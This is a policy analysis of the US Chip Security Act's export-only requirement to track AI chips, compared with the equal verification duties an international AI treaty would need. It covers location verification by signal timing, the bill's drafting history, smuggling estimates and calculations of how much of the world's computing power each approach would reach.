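# Export-only chip mandates and equal obligations under an AI treaty

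## How chip mandates and AI treaties would check computing

An export-only chip mandate is a legal duty to secure or track artificial intelligence (AI) chips once they leave the state that imposes it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create such a duty for advanced chips sent abroad but not for chips inside the United States. A symmetric obligation is a treaty duty that applies in the same form to every party, including the one that designed the checks. No treaty limiting AI development is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and the drafts mostly depend on checking computing in every country that joins. The reciprocity gap is the difference between what a state requires of chips abroad and what it accepts for chips at home. Analysts disagree about whether the gap is justified and whether it makes a treaty harder to reach, and both disputes depend partly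 on what the checks can reveal.

### AI chips and why states can count them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the newer B200. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it handles its training data well, and then to run the finished model for users. One chip is far too slow for the largest jobs, so companies put thousands of them in a data centre, a building with racks of servers, heavy power and cooling equipment, and fast links that let the chips work as one machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer training on more than 100,000 H100s.

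Governments can count chips because each one is in only one place at a time, and chipmakers can refuse to sell them. Datasets and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them and send them across a border in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives further reasons for starting with computing: developers of the most capable systems need it, large sites are easy to notice, and officials can measure it, for instance in operations per second. Supply is also concentrated in one company, TSMC, which the board estimates makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a rule aimed at them need not affect phones or cars.

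The count of AI chips is patchy so far. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but tied only 15% of the total to a specific facility. Epoch was looking for big sites through public sources, so a government with inspectors and an intelligence service would presumably do better.

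### How a chip proves where it is

Location verification means estimating where a chip is, usually from how long the chip takes to answer a server at a known location. It relies on attestation, which is a signed statement by a chip or its owner about the chip's identity, location or state. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key for this purpose, and a signature made with that key shows which chip produced it.

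The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the procedure in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, typically a number the chip has not seen before. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Signals in ordinary fibre-optic cable cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond (ms), so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

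maximum distance in km = one-way travel time in ms × 200

For example, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur might send a challenge to a chip licensed for export to Malaysia and receive the signed reply 10 ms later. The signal can have spent at most half of that time, 5 ms, travelling in one direction. At 200 km per ms, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes peninsular Malaysia, Singapore and most of Sumatra. This rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away, which is useful to an export official even though the chip's exact location remains unknown. A more cautious official could assume that the signal went by radio at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

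A slow reply proves very little. If the reply had taken 40 ms, the limit would be 4,000 km, and the chip could be in Shanghai or across the street. An owner can always add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so only a fast reply can rule out a forbidden location. IAPS therefore suggests a hard deadline. If the reply misses it, the regulator cannot exclude a forbidden location and has a reason to investigate further.

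GPS signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. Timing is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. IAPS estimates its precision at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending mostly on how close the nearest landmark is.

Real measurements support this. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) first timed a rented machine, said to be in Sofia, from 30 distant servers. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. For a rented B200, they used 168 probes around the world, including some nearby. The nearest recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km, and all the circles together placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed site. For an older chip with no reliable probe that close, the corresponding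 limit was 298 km, and they placed the chip within 270 km of its declared site. These were ordinary rentals, and Alpay and Alpay claim only that the method works for hosts that cooperate.

Smugglers can exploit the time that a location check has to allow for ordinary network delays. Internet traffic can take indirect routes. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. The deadline for a chip's reply has to allow for such delays, and *5G CATS* (2026), which simulates location checks over mobile networks, estimates that each extra millisecond lets a chip be about 100 km farther away without being detected. A smuggler with a fast private fibre line can use that margin. With a tighter deadline, some legitimate replies will fail, and if a chip shut itself down after one failure,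 owners who had done nothing wrong would lose the use of it.

Theft of the key would be worse. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let a decoy near the landmark answer in place of the chip. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying chips, though only in small-scale tests.

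The method also cannot detect when a shipment is diverted in transit, because a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out this limit in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They propose using timing as a first check, then sending inspectors or requesting live video when something looks wrong. Inspections can fail too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had staged non-working replicas, complete with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. A signed reply from a working chip is much harder to fake than a sticker. The method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

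None of this requires the chip to disclose what it is working on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that timing doesn't need a "kill switch", a way to disable the chip remotely. Timing may not even require the chip to reveal its location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip measures its distance from a landmark and attests only that it is in a permitted area. That would matter to any government asked to accept checks on sites it keeps secret.

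### Checking place and checking use

An official enforcing an export licence mainly needs to know whether a particular chip is where the licence says it is. The official starts with a list, because the seller filed paperwork, and the likely cheats are smugglers and front companies. Export rules can also restrict who uses a chip and for what, but the tools for judging what it is used for are weak. Avellar and Grunewald, who describe checks for both, rate comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as low in effectiveness, and auditing how much computing a cloud provider allots to each customer as medium.

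An inspector enforcing a treaty has to establish where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether the country has others that it never reported. For chips that a country has reported and opened to checks, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that each data centre keep a register of its chips' activity. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded jobs in a facility that both sides trust ("a tall order", they concede), and the data centre would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. These checks would not cover chips at undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to gather tamper-resistant evidence of what a cluster has done, also excludes undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the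 first part of a treaty's enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state that cheats on a treaty would also have physical control of the chips and ample time to attack their keys.

### Reciprocity and three meanings of "symmetric"

So a government could require location checks abroad for years without ever meeting the harder demands of a treaty. Whether other governments would resent that depends on what they think they are owed. In *International Organization* (1986), Robert Keohane complained that "reciprocity" had become ambiguous and distinguished two meanings. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, and in the strictest cases both sides deliver at once. For example, two states might each accept ten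 inspections in the same year. Diffuse reciprocity has a looser standard of equivalence, and the partners may be a whole group of states. One of them can give more than it gets for a while because a sense of obligation leads it to expect the exchanges to balance over time. A later article, *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), treats value and timing as separate matters, which helps here because a state might insist on equal checks and still agree to go first.

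Keohane thought that specific and diffuse reciprocity each had drawbacks as a formula for cooperation. A rival that expects specific reciprocity will compare the checks on exported chips with those Washington accepts at home, and find that Washington accepts none. An ally on good terms with Washington may accept the same checks now in return for steady access to chips and some influence later.

People who call for a "symmetric" AI treaty can mean different things by it. The simplest meaning is *the same limits*, such as every party accepting the same ceiling on the size of a training run. But two states could accept the same ceiling while only one of them let inspectors in. Requiring *the same checks* would close that loophole. Chips in Virginia would undergo the same kind of verification as chips in Malaysia or Shenzhen, and inspectors would have access to the same kinds of sites in each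 country, including military ones unless the treaty exempted them everywhere.

In the most demanding sense, equal obligations mean *the same power over the checking system*. That power includes writing the firmware, running the landmarks, choosing which chips to test and deciding what counts as a failure. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan for exports, chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD would write the firmware and run the landmarks, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would request the checks. Extending that plan to every chip on American soil would subject those chips to the same checks but leave the same companies and agency in control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points towards a more even division of power. It wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together for hidden backdoors, and it raises the possibility of neutral data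 centres that the parties would build and guard jointly.

Sharing power has a technical drawback. Landmarks near a rival's data centres give the most precise measurements but are also the easiest for the rival to seize or hack. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km.

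## Who is bound by the US mandate and who would be bound by a treaty

Under the Chip Security Act, an American company with identical data centres in Malaysia and Virginia would face checks only at the one in Malaysia. The US Secretary of Commerce alone would make most of the other choices that matter to a foreign government, such as which checks apply to whom and who sees the results.

### The duty on chips abroad

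Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered on 28 June, would add a full text of the Act to the annual defence bill. It would give the Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports (ships from one foreign country to another) or transfers within a foreign country, for instance by reselling it to a new user there. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. Covered chips include AI chips for data centres and the products that contain them, but not ordinary central processors or network switches.

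A "mechanism" can be a periodic audit or inventory at the user's site, a periodic attestation by the operator, the timing checks with a landmark server described earlier, or anything else that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. One of these is enough, and Commerce chooses which. Rehman (2026) makes this point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, about the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. That seems right, and it means the mandate could take effect without any location checks.

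The attestation option favours American companies. A cloud provider with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, may attest that it can account for all its covered chips if it certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control of them, including their repair and disposal. Amazon could in principle attest for its data centre in Frankfurt, while a German competitor could do so only if the Secretary had found it reliable. The drafting is loose here, because the conditions about secure control mention only American companies. The Secretary may also vary the required mechanisms "by geographical region and by party" (a company or other user) on grounds of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. An American cloud company in Germany might therefore send Commerce a letter once a year, while a Malaysian one had to respond to landmark servers and admit auditors.

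Commerce may also keep a record of covered chips, listing each chip's location and current user. To compile it, Commerce may demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. It may also verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any way the Secretary thinks appropriate. No provision requires Commerce to share the record with the country where the chips are.

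Officials might not hear of every failed check, because under Huizenga's June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report them but doesn't have to. A Reuters explainer in The Standard, however, describes the Act as requiring chipmakers to notify the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

The Secretary may waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but only if three conditions are all met. The mechanisms must place an undue burden on US competitiveness, they must be inconsistent with national security, and ordinary export-control powers must have failed to deal with a large enough volume of foreign chips that are not subject to the requirements. Congress gets 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but the section gives it no vote. If Huawei began selling large numbers of untracked chips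 in the Gulf, those sales would become part of the case for no longer tracking Nvidia's chips.

### The clause on chips at home

The June text has six rules of construction, which tell officials and courts how not to read the section. Nothing in it directs the Secretary to:

1. require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (confining a chip to a permitted area), or one that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity;
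2. mandate location verification that requires physical changes to a chip's hardware;
3. apply the requirements to a company that fabricates chips, such as TSMC, unless it also designs them;
4. require mechanisms for exports of products that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres;
5. limit any other enforcement authority that the Secretary or another agency head has;
6. apply any of the section's requirements or regulations to covered products in the United States.

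The domestic clause provides only that the Act does not "direct" Commerce to check chips inside the United States or to require kill switches, geofencing or hardware changes there. It does not forbid these measures, so a Secretary with some other legal authority could still try them. The Act itself gives Commerce very little authority over domestic chips, because its main duty and a later power to require stronger mechanisms both apply on export. Deleting the clause would therefore leave American data centres about as free as before. The clause mainly stops anyone from arguing that the Act reaches them.

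A cautious lawyer could have read an earlier draft of the US mandate as covering every chip sold in the United States. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, had four rules of construction and no domestic clause. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from late August, had the same four rules, but its provision on stronger mechanisms directed the Secretary to require "any covered integrated circuit product" to incorporate them, without limiting the requirement to exports. By June 2026, the provision mentioned exports again, and the bill had gained the domestic clause and the rule preserving other enforcement powers.

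Other changes loosened the duty. Both 2025 drafts called for mechanisms that could verify a chip's location and required licence holders to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. The June 2026 text calls for verification that nobody has diverted the chip, which an operator's attestation can satisfy more easily. The March committee version, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires only what is consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, so the official who must carry out the duty also helps define it.

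The July 2025 draft lists "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, among the methods for Commerce to study. The draft is a mark-up that runs old and new wording together, and its numbering suggests that the editors were deleting this item. Neither of Huizenga's texts contains it. The omission matters more for a treaty than for export control, because a treaty's inspectors would need to check what chips are computing.

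### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Act had significant bipartisan support in that committee and by mid-July was on its way into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's own defence bill. Senate Democrats were then blocking debate on the whole defence bill over its cost and the war in Iran. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by 15 October the full House had passed its defence bill, while in the Senate the Armed Services Committee had passed one.

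Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the Act and two other China bills in the final package, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported the next day. His agreement removed the last obstacle in the negotiations. House and Senate leaders had already approved. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and expected negotiators to release the package within days.

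On 4 December the final wording was still not public. The domestic clause has probably survived, since removing it would be hard to call a minimal change, and Eastland describes the duty as covering chips "sent abroad". Both chambers have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, though in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from it before passage. If the president signs in late December 2026, Commerce's first report to Congress will be due in about July 2027 and the duty will start by late December 2027.

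### Nvidia's requirement and the remote-access rule

Some foreign operators will face checks before then. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. The software verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the results will be used in Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

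The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). An open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware, the software can also use cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

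Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Some of the 100,000 may well be in the United States, since customers could adopt the tool voluntarily. Press accounts differ on who must use it. CBS News refers to data centres outside the United States and Martin to non-American providers, so it is unclear whether an American neocloud would have to use it at a site in Norway. Under either account, the requirement does not cover an American neocloud's sites in the United States, so it has the same reciprocity gap as the mandate that Congress has not yet finished legislating.

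The other recent change restricts how chips are used. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a regulation on remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. A Chinese company could previously rent thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing one. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Total processing performance is the measure of chip speed in US export law. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to an estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

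The rule took effect on 19 November and applies to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts renting that much computing to a Chinese company, the centre's owner or operator must get authorisation. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must also collect records on who owns the data centre's customers.

Whether the US rule applies depends on both location and nationality. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers, so on that wording a data centre in Virginia would seem to need no licence for chips that never left the country. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying users with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the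 exporter reports the transaction.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this history. If a court struck the rule down, the US government would again regulate mostly where chips are and who receives them.

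### The mandate beside a treaty

The table compares Huizenga's June 2026 text with a treaty whose obligations are symmetric. Negotiators could of course agree on something weaker.

| | Export-only mandate | Treaty with symmetric obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at home | Outside the duty | The same checks as in every other party |
| Chips abroad | Covered on export, re-export or transfer; Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and company | Covered in every party on the same terms; non-parties stay outside |
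| Existing stock | Outside the duty until someone re-exports or transfers it, though Commerce may verify where exported chips are | Parties declare it and open it to checks |
| Rival-made chips | Largely outside; enough of them can help justify a waiver | Covered, whoever made them |
| Military chips | Outside the duty at home; no exemption abroad, but Commerce may vary the mechanism by user | Covered in every party or exempt in every party |
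| Who holds the data | Commerce and the companies that run the checks | A body that the parties choose, or the parties jointly |
| Who may inspect | Commerce decides how to verify; visits abroad depend in practice on the host's consent | Inspectors with the same rights in every party |

In practice, the US mandate and a treaty differ most in how they treat existing chips. An export official can ignore an H100 that has been in a Singapore data centre since 2024 and is staying there, but a treaty inspector cannot, because ten thousand old chips can still train a model. Chips made by a rival are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

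The row on military chips is the least settled. The June text does not mention American forces overseas, so whether a Pentagon server in Germany would need a chip security mechanism depends on how the Commerce Department applies its existing export rules to the US government. The parties to a symmetric treaty could exempt military sites, but Washington would then have to accept the same exemption for the People's Liberation Army.

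### How much computing each would reach

The size of the gap depends mostly on where chips are. Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The calculation below uses those shares and makes several assumptions:

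- Day one is the date when the duty starts, about a year after enactment, and the national shares stay the same until then and for two years afterwards.
- Computing power shipped since 2022 stands for everything installed. No chip retires or moves to another country.
- After day one, every new chip that goes to a country other than the United States or China is a covered chip with a working mechanism, and the Secretary grants no waivers.
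- The mandate reaches no chips in China. Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres are near zero, Chinese-made chips are outside the mandate, and smuggled chips have already escaped it.
- World capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, the current rate according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures capacity by power use.

On day one the mandate reaches 0% of world capacity on a strict reading, because nobody has yet exported a chip under it. The most generous figure is 18%, which would require Commerce to use its verification power on every exported chip already in place. After two years the total has grown by a factor of 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. Of every 4.84 units of computing, 3.84 are new, or 79%, so the mandate's share is

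18% × (1 − 1/2.2²) ≈ 14%.

| Location | Share of world capacity | Mandate, day one | Mandate, after two years | Treaty that every state joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| China | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Everywhere else | 18% | 0% (at most 18%) | 14% (at most 18%) | 18% |
| World | 100% | 0% (at most 18%) | 14% (at most 18%) | 100% |

The growth rate matters because only new chips count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, which would raise the two-year figure to 16%. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, and at that rate the two-year figure would be only about 6%.

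The 2.2-fold rate has some independent support. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at 15 million in January, counting all chips in terms of one standard model, the H100. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million in May. Together these figures imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year, although both are round and publication dates are a poor guide to when the chips arrived.

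China's share is less certain. Europe 2031 puts it at around 5% in H100 equivalents and 11.5% by power use, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China had 5% and the missing five points were in third countries, the mandate would reach 18% after two years, and no plausible correction would bring it near half.

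The 14% would not all be under close watch either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of world capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the American share by location, but it measures something different, because these companies also run data centres abroad. If, for illustration, a tenth of their capacity were in third countries, it would account for 7 of the 18 points, and the companies could ask to cover it with their own attestations. Ownership also doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on.

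A treaty would need to cover far more of the world's chips. If only the United States and China joined, it would apply to 82% of world capacity, and either of them could still rent or hide chips in a third country. How many chips inspectors must account for depends on how small a violation they want to rule out. Suppose the parties want to prevent a secret training run on 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest clusters described earlier. That is 0.5% of a world total of 20 million, so inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of all chips to be sure that too few were left over. To rule out a run on 10,000 H100s, they would have to account for 99.95%. A real treaty could accept lower percentages, because these assume that one cheat could gather every unaccounted-for chip, and many of those chips would belong to unconnected owners. But the requirement becomes stricter as the industry grows.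 After two years of 2.2-fold growth a year, 100,000 H100s would be about 0.1% of the world's stock.

The mandate's figure is low mostly because it excludes chips in the United States. The duty can eventually apply to a fifth of the 90% of capacity outside China. If Congress required the same mechanisms for new chips in American data centres, the two-year figure would rise from 14% to 71% on the same assumptions. All chips in China and all older chips elsewhere would still be unchecked.

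## The case for binding only exported chips

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act present it as a measure against smuggling, and for that purpose it only needs to cover chips that might end up in China. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "if we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that the Chinese military won't get them (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and a co-sponsor, also spoke only of exported chips when she said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", as Eastland reports.

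### Enforcing a ban that already exists

US law restricts sending advanced chips to China but not buying them within the United States. Smuggling a chip out of the country is an export, so the mandate applies at that point. On this view, checking the millions of chips that never leave the country would cost money without catching any smugglers.

Tom Cotton, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, and Bill Huizenga made the enforcement case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They quoted Lutnick's head of export control, who feared that the smuggling his officials catch is "just the tip of the iceberg". They also cited the new Super Micro indictment, including its allegations about replica servers. Prosecutors say the scheme sent $2.5 billion of servers towards China through a sham company in South-East Asia. The Super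 Micro co-founder they charged has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports.

The sponsors' other major example is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company spun off from a Chinese state-owned cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). US authorities are investigating the company, which denies wrongdoing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’*.

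Weeks before House members questioned him on 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. He told the members he didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the committee's account in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, concluded that Nvidia "really didn't know where the chips were ending up" (Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Admits Nvidia Chips Were Diverted To China*).

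The mandate could have caught a diversion like the one alleged, depending on which mechanism Commerce chose. A timing check would have flagged a chip moved from Malaysia to Shanghai. Dummy servers might have fooled an audit, and an attestation would have relied entirely on the operator's honesty.

Critics of an export-only mandate can point to chips that smugglers bought inside the United States. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export, according to the Justice Department. One of their orders was for 2,400 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for $55.6 million, according to court papers found by The Wire China. Prosecutors in the same operation charged the head of a Virginia-based IT company. They say the network put a fake brand name on Nvidia chips and misdescribed them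 on export forms, according to Mondaq.

A duty that begins with export would have done little in that case, because people who disguise a chip to get it past customs will not enrol it for tracking. A domestic record of who holds which chips might have shown that a buyer in Texas had received hundreds and was running none. An op-ed in CyberScoop proposes moving enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor", which presumably means starting before a chip's destination is decided.

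The known cases support the sponsors, though. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of them, or 89%. Both cases involve buyers in South-East Asia, so an export mandate would cover their chips. Hao Global accounts for fewer than 2,000. But an effective mandate would give smugglers a reason to buy in Texas instead of Singapore, which would strengthen the case for a domestic record.

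### How many chips get through

Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In October, an Nvidia spokesperson had called the diversion "insignificant". The dispute is now about how many chips were diverted, and the public estimates are rough.

| Estimate | Year covered | Chips smuggled into China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
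| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

Supporters most often cite the lowest figure in the table, which comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. Its researchers counted listings on Chinese marketplaces and called some of that data "patchy and likely unreliable". The newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for its own.

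Epoch AI's estimate, published on 29 April 2026, is the most detailed. At the export end of the trade, its researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for error, and scaled them up for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of dealers by what each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods produced the median of 660,000 mentioned earlier.

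The two methods share some cases, and the second relies heavily on CNAS, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The result also depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

Epoch AI reported on 17 September 2026 that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, although customs data can disagree for other reasons. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and judged that its own count "almost certainly" understated the problem.

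This is good evidence that smuggling is large, but not a reliable measure of its size. Epoch AI's figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the latest rule changes.

### The American lead

Many supporters care about smuggling because they think the United States is in a race. Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, told Huang at the Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing "is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mast called the bill a matter of "winning the AI Arms Race" and mentioned decisions about nuclear weapons. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, also describes an arms race.

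The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, argues in the same terms. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* attributes the American lead to more and better chips, and puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%. Some Chinese researchers agree about the cause. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the shortage of computing power.

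A government that believes this will not want to slow its own companies in return for a rival's promise. President Trump has repeatedly defended AI as essential to keeping America pre-eminent. On 3 December he signed a law to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure, which his administration says will allow more data centres (Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

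Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, which implies a Chinese share of about 9%, or 6% without smuggling. With 72% in the United States, perfect enforcement would have raised the American advantage from about 8 to 1 to about 12 to 1. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites a much higher estimate, a 21- to 49-fold advantage if the United States exported no chips to China at all, but this presumably counts only one year's new chips and leaves out those already installed.

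Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Khawam says the cap on these sales would let China buy nearly 900,000. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but a tracking rule alone would not prevent the sales from resuming.

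This is why Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, want more than tracking. Their own bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. They said in a joint statement that it would "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips" (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

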